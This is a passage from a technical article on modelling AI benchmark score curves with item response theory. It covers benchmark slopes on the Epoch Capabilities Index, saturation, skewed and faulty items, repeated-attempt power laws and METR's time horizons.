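where C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. This is the two-parameter item curve applied to a whole benchmark, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. They estimated all three quantities from the 1,324 scores described earlier, without using release dates or compute. Every model had scores on at least four benchmarks. This overlap is what connects old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones.

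Scores alone can't determine the units of capability and difficulty, because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of WinoGrande to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

If α reflects the spread of difficulty, as they assume, the relationship is inverse: a high α means a narrow spread, and a low α means a wide one. The earlier rule for adding variances makes this more precise. If the difficulties have a spread of s and each item's curve has a width of w, then

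α ≈ 1.7 / √(s² + w²).

A slope of 2 therefore implies a total width of about 0.85 units. The difficulty spread can't be larger than that, but it could be much smaller if the individual item curves rise gradually.

Epoch AI now maintains an updated version of the model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the 2025 paper is about 24 ECI points, so slopes per ECI point are much smaller numbers. The table lists five slopes and the rise durations they imply if capability grows by 13 ECI points a year, roughly the long-run rate in the paper.

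| Benchmark | Slope α per ECI point | ECI points from 10% to 90% | Rise duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 0.08 | 55 | 4.2 years |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 0.12 | 37 | 2.8 years |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, first version | about 0.15 | 29 | 2.3 years |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 0.21 | 21 | 1.6 years |
| OTIS Mock AIME | about 0.26 | 17 | 1.3 years |

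Epoch AI states the slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The other three are rough fits to the scores and ECI values that Epoch AI published for models released up to September 2025. The FrontierMath slope is the least certain, because no model in that data scored above 27%.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, so their curves differ only in steepness. A model with an ECI of 140 should score higher on WeirdML, the shallower benchmark (39% versus 25% on ARC-AGI), while a model with an ECI of 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI (72% versus 59% on WeirdML). The same reversal occurs with the items of different discrimination described earlier.

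### From steepness to rise duration

The logistic function climbs from 10% to 90% over 2 ln 9, or 4.39, units, so a benchmark's score makes the same climb over 4.39/α units of capability. If the best models gain g units a year,

rise duration = 4.39 / (α × g).

Ho and colleagues estimate g at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At 0.55, the rise takes 8 years for α = 1, 4 years for α = 2 and 2 years for α = 4. The uncertainty in g alone means the time for α = 2 could be between 3.3 and 4.9 years.

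Scores on two real benchmarks rose somewhat faster than predicted. For GPQA Diamond, the scores of four models from Claude 3 Opus to Grok 4, corrected for guessing, give a slope of about 2.9 in the paper's units. With that slope, the formula predicts that the rise would take 2.8 years, but it took 2.4. On OTIS Mock AIME, the best score went from 10% in July 2024 to 91% in August 2025, which is just over 12 months, while the table predicts nearly 16. Capability growing faster than its long-run average could explain both differences. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, it grew by about 18 ECI points a year, and at that rate the predicted rise for OTIS Mock AIME takes 11 or 12 months.

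These are weak tests, because the slopes and capabilities come partly from the same scores that the formula is supposed to predict. They mostly check whether capability grew at a steady rate, and over short periods it didn't. The best OTIS Mock AIME score jumped from 10% to 47% in seven weeks when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. If capability had grown steadily at 13 points a year, that rise would have taken seven months.

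The formula also fails for models that are stronger or weaker in one area than they are overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers have almost the same ECI, 136.2 and 136.4. But on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude scored 22% and Llama scored 51%.

Faulty items can cause another kind of forecasting failure by limiting the highest score a model can reach. Errors in the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers limited raw scores to about 57%, so a forecast of when scores would reach 90% would have been meaningless, even with an accurate slope.

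The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their model overestimates it for the newest ones, because nearly all available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Many combinations of slope and difficulty fit such scores about equally well, and they can imply very different dates for when scores will rise steeply.

### Similar difficulties and weak items

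A benchmark's score curve gets steeper as its items get closer in difficulty, but the width of the individual items' own curves limits how steep it can get. Truong and colleagues estimated difficulty spreads of 0.19 for BoolQ and 0.55 for ARC Challenge. If steepness depended only on difficulty spread, BoolQ's curve would be nearly three times as steep as ARC Challenge's.

The next table applies the formula for α to items of different discrimination. The discrimination values are invented, and all items on a benchmark have the same value.

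| Discrimination of each item | α with difficulty spread 0.19 | α with difficulty spread 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 2.15 |

When items discriminate weakly, the spread of their difficulties has no visible effect on the curve's steepness. Even at a discrimination of 3, the curve for the benchmark with the narrower spread is only about a third steeper. A benchmark with BoolQ's spread and a discrimination of 0.3 would have a far shallower curve than one with ARC Challenge's spread and a discrimination of 1.

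The real BoolQ seems to resemble this shallow case, as the low information from its items suggested. Truong and colleagues sorted models by average result and questions by estimated difficulty, then plotted the probability that each model would answer each question correctly. On ARC Challenge, the probabilities rise smoothly from weak models and hard questions to strong models and easy ones. BoolQ and HellaSwag show almost no gradient. If all the questions were equally hard but discriminated well, the probabilities would still rise clearly from the weakest models to the strongest.

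This comparison is approximate. Truong and colleagues estimated capability separately for each benchmark, so BoolQ's spread of 0.19 and ARC Challenge's spread of 0.55 may not be in exactly the same units.

A low slope on Epoch AI's scale is therefore ambiguous. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 corresponds to a total width of about 21 ECI points, and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 to about 8. WeirdML's tasks may vary more in difficulty, or success on each task may rise more gradually as models improve. WeirdML scores models on code they submit in at most five attempts, so luck could contribute to a gradual rise. Repeated runs on each task would measure its effect. According to the earlier calculation for multi-step tasks, requiring more steps in each task would do little to make success on that task rise more steeply.

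### Removing items that models already solve

Designers often remove questions that current models can answer, which cuts off the easy end of the difficulty distribution. In the earlier example, with a difficulty spread of 1.2 and an item width of 0.5, the score rises from 10% to 90% over 3.3 units of capability. If the designer removes every item of below-average difficulty, the spread of the remaining items falls to about 0.72. The score then starts to rise at a higher capability, but goes from 10% to 90% over 2.2 units.

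Filtering can also create an early rise in scores without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 items, and the designer runs it once and removes the 30 or so items it solves. Its recorded score on the remaining 70 is zero. On a second run, it will solve about 21 of them, or 30%, because some items that the model could solve survived the filter by luck.

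Choosing items that one model fails has a similar effect, because models only partly agree on which items are hard. Some of these items will fall in areas where that model is unusually weak, and a different model of equal capability will do better on them. Running several models from different developers, several times each, reduces both effects. It also removes more items, which makes the benchmark harder and may make its curve even steeper.

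Epoch AI's own collection has a related bias. Epoch prioritizes benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, so it is more likely to add a new benchmark if the items are hard for current models.

### Mixing subjects and tiers

Combining easy and hard groups of items stretches a score curve. Suppose a benchmark has two subjects of equal size, each with a difficulty spread of 1, and their average difficulties are 2 units apart. The variance within each subject is 1 and the variance between the subjects is also 1, so the spread of the whole benchmark is √2, or about 1.4. With an item width of 0.5, the combined curve's rise is about a third longer than either subject's. Reporting the subjects separately would give two steeper curves, one after the other. Dividing FrontierMath into tiers has this effect, among others.

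Subjects can differ in the skills they require as well as in difficulty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and a fourth for older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has four weights, called loadings, that set how much each skill affects its score.

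In such a model, a benchmark's steepness over time depends on which skills it tests. Two benchmarks might each depend on one skill, with the same loading of 2. If the first skill grows by 0.8 units a year and the second by 0.3, the scores will take 2.7 and 7.3 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Someone who fitted a single capability number to both would conclude that the first benchmark had a much higher α, and might infer a narrower spread of difficulty, when the difference actually came from what developers had taught their models.

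The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-number version. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human results in the data, since most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. The four skills are also hard to estimate. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the fit converged on one set of skills only after the researchers added assumptions about how people and successive model releases rank. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

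The "Claudiness" mentioned earlier also appears in Ho and colleagues' prediction errors. Claude models tended to beat the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and to fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Such differences flatten a single curve fitted to several developers' models.

### Steeper benchmarks or faster progress

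The rate of capability growth affects every benchmark at once. If that rate doubles, every rise takes half as long, even with the same items. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in their data in April 2024, when growth in the best models' capability went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. For a benchmark with α = 2, that would shorten the rise from 6.2 years to 3.2. However, their method produces many false positives, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

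Later evidence also favors a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of trend on four measures, judging each type by how well it predicted results up to six months ahead. On three measures (the ECI, the length of task that agents can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best type used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

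The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This could mean that the acceleration was limited to the kinds of mathematics and programming that developers had trained for, where a computer can check the answers. Recent training has not emphasized working under WeirdML's conditions, which allow five submissions and no outside tools. But the data included only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

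In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) offers a different explanation of the speed-up. He compared the slopes in Epoch AI's model and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones. The estimation procedure pulls slopes toward a common value, and when he switched this off, the ratio rose to about 2. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Adding them may have tilted the general capability scale toward those skills, making the same models appear to improve faster.

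On this account, WeirdML is a useful comparison because it is a single benchmark with a low slope and did not change when new benchmarks joined the index. Its steady growth fits Lewis's explanation, but it fits equally well with Epoch AI's suggestion that reasoning models have improved mainly on tasks like those in their training. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive. The ratio of 1.5 also depends on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same logistic shape, and we can't tell from it whether newer benchmarks have a narrower spread of difficulty, sharper items or closer links to what developers train for.

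If these estimates are right, slopes 1.5 times as high would shorten rises by a third and the doubling of capability growth would shorten them by half, together turning a six-year rise into a two-year one. But the two effects may overlap, because the model estimates slopes and capabilities from the same scores. If it underestimates the newer slopes, it will overestimate recent growth in capability as a result.

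Lewis's analysis doesn't settle what happened on the benchmarks with the fastest recent rises. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, when it launched in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier. Because 40% of the items in the old version had errors, the earlier 5% is equivalent to about 8% of the items without errors.

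The formula gives the slope or capability growth that these rises would require. The log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), rise by the slope α for every point of capability. The table first gives the slope required if capability grows at its long-run rate of 13 ECI points a year, then the growth required if the slope is 0.21, as it is for ARC-AGI.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
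| Time between the scores | 8 months | 14 months |
| Rise in log-odds | at least 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Slope needed at 13 points a year | at least 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Yearly growth needed at a slope of 0.21 | at least 39 points | 25 points |

With ordinary growth, ARC-AGI-3 would have to be three times as steep as ARC-AGI, and Tier 4 twice as steep. Both slopes would be well above the 0.26 of OTIS Mock AIME. Narrow difficulty ranges alone are therefore an unlikely but possible explanation, since a tier that contains only the hardest problems leaves out the easier part of the range.

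Faster capability growth could explain both rises even if neither curve is unusually steep. Both benchmarks could have ARC-AGI's slope if capability grew by 14 points a year until March 2026 and by 39 afterward. But 39 points a year is three times the long-run rate, and the earlier finding that the capability index sped up less than OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't directly support so large a change. The most likely explanation is a mixture of faster general progress, fairly steep curves and extra progress on the skills these benchmarks test.

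The exact figures deserve little weight because small changes in a score near 0% or 100% change its log-odds a lot. Lowering the final Tier 4 score from 97.6% to 95%, for example, would reduce the required slope from 0.40 to 0.35. The revised tier may also differ from the old one in ways that the correction for errors doesn't capture. A better test would follow the same models on a shallow benchmark over the same months. If general capability had started improving three times as fast, scores on that benchmark would have sped up too, whereas if the cause were narrow benchmarks or specialized training, they would have stayed on their old trend.

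Ho and colleagues tried to detect specialized training by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 and later. In one group, at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score, which suggests that developers paid attention to the benchmark. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on that group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The comparison therefore found no clear sign of specialized training up to late 2025. It provides little evidence about later benchmarks, and it could miss training for a skill that improves scores in both groups.

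### Precision and range

A benchmark designer has to choose between measuring a narrow range of capability precisely and measuring a wide range less precisely. Epoch AI notes that steep benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range. How much precision the designer loses by covering a wider range depends on the items.

Each item provides a²P(1 − P) of information, and the typical error of the capability estimate is one over the square root of the total. The table shows this error for four invented benchmarks of 100 items each. In two of them, all the items have the same difficulty, and in the other two, difficulties are normally distributed with a spread of 2 units.

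| Model's distance from the average difficulty | a = 1, same difficulty | a = 1, spread 2 | a = 4, same difficulty | a = 4, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.46 | no useful estimate | 0.29 |

With gradual items, spreading out the difficulties reduces precision only slightly, because each item already gives some information about a wide range of models. With sharp items, the narrow benchmark is more than twice as precise as the wide one in the center but almost useless two units away. If model ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the score on the narrow benchmark with sharp items would rise from 10% to 90% in two years, while the same rise on the wide benchmark with sharp items would take more than nine.

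Adding items can restore the lost precision. The wide benchmark with sharp items would need about five times as many to be as precise in the center as the narrow one. That may be affordable for arithmetic problems that a program generates, but not for research-level mathematics problems that experts have to write and check. A designer with a small budget may reasonably prefer a narrow benchmark and expect to replace it soon.

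Many benchmarks become saturated quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, as the calculation above suggests.

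Part of that relationship is built into their index, though, because it compares the gap between the first and fifth models with an error that shrinks as the number of items grows. The index also readily classifies benchmarks as saturated because it calculates the error from the square root of the number of items, so a 400-item benchmark gets the error of a 20-item test. If the top scores are around 90%, a gap of more than five points between first and fifth place can still count as high saturation, although the ordinary sampling error on 400 items would be small enough to distinguish the two models.

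Designers can avoid some of the trade-off with adaptive tests like those of Truong and colleagues, which draw on a pool of questions with a wide range of difficulty but give each model only the few that suit its level. This makes the test cheaper to run, but someone still has to write the whole pool and estimate the difficulty of every question, including those no model can solve yet.

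## Skewed difficulty distributions and lopsided curves

On a logistic score curve, going from 10% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 90%. Real benchmarks may be less symmetric. If most items are of similar difficulty and a few are much harder, the score rises quickly as models solve the main group, then slowly as they solve the harder items. A long tail of very easy items has the opposite effect, so the score rises slowly at first and then quickly.

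Suppose ten items have difficulties of −1.1, −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0, and each flips from failed to solved when capability reaches its difficulty. Going from the first solved item to the fifth takes a 1.3-unit increase in capability, and solving the other five takes another 2.8 units.

### Gompertz and complementary log-log curves

With many items spaced in this way, the score follows the Gompertz curve,

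score = exp(−e^(−x)),

where x is capability, rescaled so that the curve is steepest at x = 0. The score there is 1/e, or 37%. Solving the formula for x gives x = −ln(−ln(score)), so the curve reaches 10% at −0.83, 50% at 0.37 and 90% at 2.25. The first half of the rise takes 1.20 units and the second half 1.88.

Turning the curve around gives the complementary log-log curve,

score = 1 − exp(−e^x),

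which describes a benchmark with a long tail of easy items. It is steepest at 63%, and its two halves take 1.88 and 1.20 units.

The difference matters for forecasting. Suppose scores on three benchmarks have each taken two years to rise from 10% to 50%, and capability keeps growing at a steady rate.

| Curve | Steepest at a score of | Time from 50% to 90% | Time from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
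| Complementary log-log | 63% | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Logistic | 50% | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Gompertz | 37% | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |

On GPQA Diamond, the best scores, corrected for guessing, took about 14 months to rise from 10% to 50% and 15 months to rise from 50% to 90%, based on interpolation between the scores listed at the start. But if capability began to grow twice as fast in April 2024, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the second rise covered about 65% more capability than the first. That would make the curve slightly more lopsided than a Gompertz curve. Since their method often detects accelerations that aren't there, GPQA Diamond's curve could be either symmetrical or clearly skewed.

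Gradual items partly hide a skew in difficulty. The usual measure of skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and 1.14 for the difficulties behind a Gompertz curve. Average cubed distances add up for independent quantities, just as variances do, and a symmetrical item curve contributes nothing. With difficulty spread s and item width w,

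skewness of the score curve = skewness of the difficulties × (s / √(s² + w²))³.

In the earlier example, with a spread of 1.2 and a width of 0.5, the score curve keeps 79% of the skewness. If the spread and the width are equal, it keeps only 35%.

### Lopsided items

The items' own curves can also be asymmetrical. Psychometricians sometimes use the Gompertz and complementary log-log curves for single items, as in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, which compares models for an international school test. A more flexible model, which Fumiko Samejima proposed in 2000, raises the usual item curve to a power:

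P = σ(a(θ − b))^ξ.

If ξ is a whole number, this is the earlier formula for a task that needs ξ equally difficult steps. The curve is steepest where P = (ξ/(ξ + 1))^ξ, which is 50% for one step, 42% for three and close to 37% for a very large number. A benchmark of many-step tasks with no spread in difficulty would therefore still have a nearly Gompertz curve.

Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, studied a test in which the number of steps varied while the question stayed the same. In this information technology certification test, 648 people saw the answer options one at a time, in random order, and had to accept or reject each. One mistake made the whole item wrong, so people who saw the right option late had more judgments to get right. On items with one right option, the success rate fell from 64%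 with one required judgment to 31% with four, and the estimated ξ rose from 0.62 to 1.82.

Samejima's model fitted the results better than a two-parameter model with a separate difficulty and discrimination for each number of judgments, once the comparison accounted for Samejima's model having fewer parameters. This supports the idea that extra steps make an item's curve lopsided. However, ξ only tripled when the number of judgments quadrupled, and a version that forced the two to grow in proportion fitted worse, so ξ is not literally a count of steps.

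The asymmetry reverses when an item counts as solved if any of ε independent attempts succeeds. *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory* (2019) describes the resulting curve, 1 − (1 − σ(a(θ − b)))^ε, which is a mirror image of Samejima's. With five attempts, it is steepest where the probability of solving the item is 60%.

To test whether a benchmark's curve is lopsided because its difficulties are skewed or because its items' own curves are lopsided, evaluators could estimate difficulties from one set of models, group items of nearly equal difficulty, and plot each group's score for a different set of models. If the groups' curves are symmetrical but the whole benchmark's curve is not, the items' own curves are not the cause. If every group's curve is lopsided in the same direction, the items' own curves are at least part of the cause.

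A benchmark's curve can be lopsided even when each item's curve is symmetrical and the item difficulties are symmetrically distributed. This happens if scores on the harder items rise more gradually, which stretches the upper half of the benchmark's curve as a tail of hard items would. Comparing the widths of the groups' curves would reveal this.

The capability estimates used in such a test should not assume that item curves are symmetrical. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) warns that if the true curves are lopsided, a symmetrical model can hide this by stretching the capability scale.

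### Observed difficulty distributions

The share of models that solve each item is the simplest evidence of how difficult a benchmark's items are. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports these shares for a benchmark on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting a person's life from their time of birth. Six models each answered every four-option question once. All six solved 1,118 of the 2,492 questions (44.86%), and none solved 204 (8.19%). Li and Huang describe the distribution as bimodal, with two peaks.

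A single cluster of difficulties can produce the two peaks in this histogram. The models had first answered a larger set of 3,000 questions, where they averaged 77%. All six solved 53% of that set, and all six failed 7%. Suppose the difficulties follow a single normal curve with a spread 1.6 times the item width, the ratio implied by Wang's comparison of similar models. Six equally able models with an average score of 77% would then all solve about 52% of the questions and all fail about 6%. Most questions are too easy or too hard to separate models of such similar ability, so they fall at the two ends of the histogram.

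The histogram also doesn't show the shape of the tails. A question that all six models solved could be slightly too easy for them or trivial, and its difficulty has no finite best estimate in the one-parameter model. In the larger set, 60% of the questions were solved by all the models or by none. The difficulty a program reports for these questions depends heavily on the program's starting assumptions, yet these questions determine how a score curve begins and ends.

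A more varied group of models leaves fewer items at the ends. In Hakim's test of 31 models of very different sizes, 27% of the problems were at either end, compared with 60% in the larger Bazi set. *STEM* (2025) describes the difficulties in six benchmarks as polarized, and the same caution applies wherever researchers infer difficulty from the share of models that succeed.

Selecting items by their results changes the histogram further. Li and Huang shortened the Bazi benchmark by removing 508 questions, including 477 that all six models had solved and one that no model had solved. This lowered the share of questions that every model solved from 53% to 45% and raised the share that none solved from 7% to 8%, although the remaining questions and the models' answers to them did not change.

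This kind of selection can make a symmetrical benchmark lopsided. In the earlier example of normally distributed difficulties, a designer removed every item of below-average difficulty. The remaining distribution starts abruptly at its easy end and has a long tail of hard items. The score on these items rises from 10% to 50% over about 0.96 units of capability and from 50% to 90% over 1.27, so the second rise requires about a third more capability than the first. Removing the hardest items, perhaps because nobody can check their answers, would have the opposite effect.

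Sun and colleagues avoided some of these problems by estimating difficulties from models with a very wide range of ability. In their data, the benchmarks with the largest distances from an even spread included MATH-500 (0.164), MBPP+ (programming problems, 0.163), IFEval (instruction following, 0.159), and MedQA (medical exam questions, 0.157). The distance doesn't indicate whether the long tail is on the easy or the hard side.

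It doesn't even show that there is a skew. A sample of 500 normally distributed difficulties, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would typically have a distance of about 0.12, and difficulties that produce a Gompertz curve would have a distance of about 0.22. MATH-500's distance lies between the two, but so does that of a symmetrical distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as the logistic, at about 0.15. Publishing the skewness of a benchmark's estimated difficulties, with its uncertainty, would be more useful for predicting the shape of the benchmark's score curve.

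### Hard items and faulty items

Some items that no model solves are hard, and others have a wrong answer key or no single right answer. If 10% of a benchmark's items are faulty and models never match the faulty keys, its score cannot exceed 90%. Before the score reaches 90%, this ceiling can look much like a tail of hard items. The table compares how much capability two parts of the rise require.

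| Curve | Capability from 50% to 85%, relative to 10% to 50% |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.79 |
| Logistic with a 90% ceiling | 1.13 |
| Gompertz | 1.21 |

If models keep improving, their scores will pass 90% on the Gompertz benchmark but not on the faulty one.

Item response theory can help separate the two by adding a ceiling d to each item's curve:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the success rate of very weak models. A hard but valid item has a high b and a d near 1, so the best models begin to solve it. An item with a wrong key has a low d, because even a very capable model rarely gives the keyed answer.

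Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Direct estimates of d were unreliable because most ended up at one extreme or the other. Land and Bikel instead fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit better. More capable models were usually less likely to give the keyed answer to flagged items.

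They flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, combining the judgments of several strong models, classed 81% of these as mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The flagging and GPT-5.4's check are not independent, because both depend on strong models' judgments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the results, but that can't rule out an error that most strong models share.

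Land and Bikel flagged as faulty only 21 of 4,861 problems from a multiple-choice version of MATH, but 32% of the items in one part of RM-Bench, where models choose the better of two responses. In that part, the response marked as better was often deliberately brief and the alternative was detailed, so a rule for building the test sometimes conflicted with what made a response good.

On GPQA Diamond, they flagged 6 of the 165 items they used, a rate that would give about seven in the full set of 198. The best model in early 2026 missed nine. The missed items may not be the flagged ones, but the similar numbers suggest that much of the remaining gap could be a ceiling rather than a tail of hard questions.

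An earlier analysis of GPQA Diamond probably mistook hard questions for flawed ones. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated ceilings for 41,871 items on 11 benchmarks from the results of 12 models. GPQA Diamond had the second-lowest average ceiling, after TheoremQA, a set of problems that require scientific and mathematical theorems. They attributed both benchmarks' low ceilings to flawed question design. But later models gave the keyed answer to 95% of GPQA Diamond's questions, so most of the questions that looked unanswerable were probably just too hard for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5.

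Mislabeled items are easier to find with more models, especially strong ones. Of the 100 items that Land and Bikel's method ranked as most suspicious, 98% were mislabeled when it used all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. By that standard, the six models in the Bazi study are too few to show how many of the 204 unsolved questions are faulty. Faulty questions are a serious concern in that study because a language model wrote and checked the answer key.

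Two kinds of items remain ambiguous even with many models, and only a person who knows the subject can tell whether they are mislabeled or just hard. Land and Bikel excluded items from the fit when all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items don't help estimate the curves. Every model got most of these items right. They separately examined the few that every model got wrong as possible labeling errors, but an extremely hard question would produce the same results. They also note that a valid item can look mislabeled if weak models guess at random and stronger ones all choose a tempting wrong option, as Wu and Lo suggested happens on some hard questions. Later models could still solve such an item.

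A model can also exceed the ceiling by learning the faulty key. Land and Bikel tested one model, built to rate other models' responses, that gave the same answer as 78% of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark's answers or on data with the same biases.

### Repeated attempts and the hard tail

The best evidence that a tail of hard items controls an average score comes from giving one model many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. For a problem with p = 1%, the chance of failing every attempt is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

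The average over many problems can fall far more slowly. In the experiment on mathematics problems described earlier, the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. They proved exactly when this happens. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across problems. Then, for large k,

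−ln(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ A · k^(−b)

if and only if, for p near zero,

f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) · p^(b−1),

where A and b are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The "only if" part also requires f to be reasonably smooth near zero. When failures are rare, the left side of the first formula is almost equal to the failure rate.

This is because after k attempts, the model has probably solved every problem with p well above 1/k. Nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with p below roughly 1/k, and their share of all problems is proportional to k^(−b) by the second formula. If success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem's success probability is above some positive minimum, the average eventually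 falls exponentially too, not as a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 problems from MATH. The distribution of single-attempt success probabilities had the predicted kind of tail near zero. They estimated b both from that tail and from the curve of average success against number of attempts, and the estimates agreed closely. Both estimates came from the same data, so their agreement is more a check on the mathematics than a new prediction.

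The results on individual problems make the case convincing, because the average alone has other explanations. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had fitted similar curves for mathematics and coding in two ways. One gave each problem its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The other gave every problem the same failure probability but assumed that later attempts added less and less new information. Both described the averages well. The exponential fall in the failure rate on each problem supports the first explanation, since the second would also slow progress on individual problems.

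In Levi's first version, b was about 0.35 and the average failure rate on one attempt was between 85% and 98%, so most of the problems were hard for these models. With b = 0.35, making ten times as many attempts still leaves 45% of the failures. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) note that values of b below 1 are common, and they work out that for an unlimited supply of such problems, the average number of attempts needed to solve one is infinite. A system that works on each problem until it succeeds therefore spends more and more of its time stuck. They prove that it would solve more problems by making one attempt at each and returning later to those it failed.

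A real benchmark can follow the power law only over a limited range. With 128 problems, the exponential curve of the hardest problem the model can solve dominates the average after enough attempts. Researchers also can't measure success probabilities much smaller than one over the number of attempts they sampled.

The horizontal axis in all this work is the number of attempts by one model, not capability. Applying the result to better models requires an assumption about how success on very hard items changes with capability. In the one-parameter model, p is close to e^(θ − b) on such items, where b is again item difficulty. A power-law tail in p with exponent 0.35 then means that the density of item difficulties falls as e^(−0.35b) at the hard end. The benchmark's failure rate would eventually halve with every 2.0 units of capability, whereas the failure rate on a single item halves with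 every 0.7. The tail would slow the end of the rise just as it slows progress from repeated attempts, but the MATH experiment tested only repeated attempts.

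## Difficulty measured without using model scores

Nearly all the item difficulties described so far are estimated from AI models' own results, so an item that few models solve gets a high difficulty. Saying that models solve an item late because it is difficult is then circular, since its difficulty only reflects how late they solve it. This circularity also makes the difficulty explanation too easy to confirm, because the estimated difficulties will spread out in a way that matches the score curve whatever the reason models solve items at different times.

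Truong and colleagues estimated item difficulties from some models' results and used them to predict the results of other models. This tests whether the order of the items by difficulty is stable, but it doesn't explain the order, and it doesn't help with items that no model has solved yet. For that we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models' results. One is human success rates, which agree only partly with difficulty for models. Two others are the time people need for a task and ratings of the skills it demands.

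### METR's time horizons

METR uses human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Alexander Barry of METR sets out the formula in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter item curve with log t as difficulty and log h as capability, except that METR fits β to each agent and not to each task. Only h and β depend on the agent's results, because t comes from timing people.

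With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are close to these rates.

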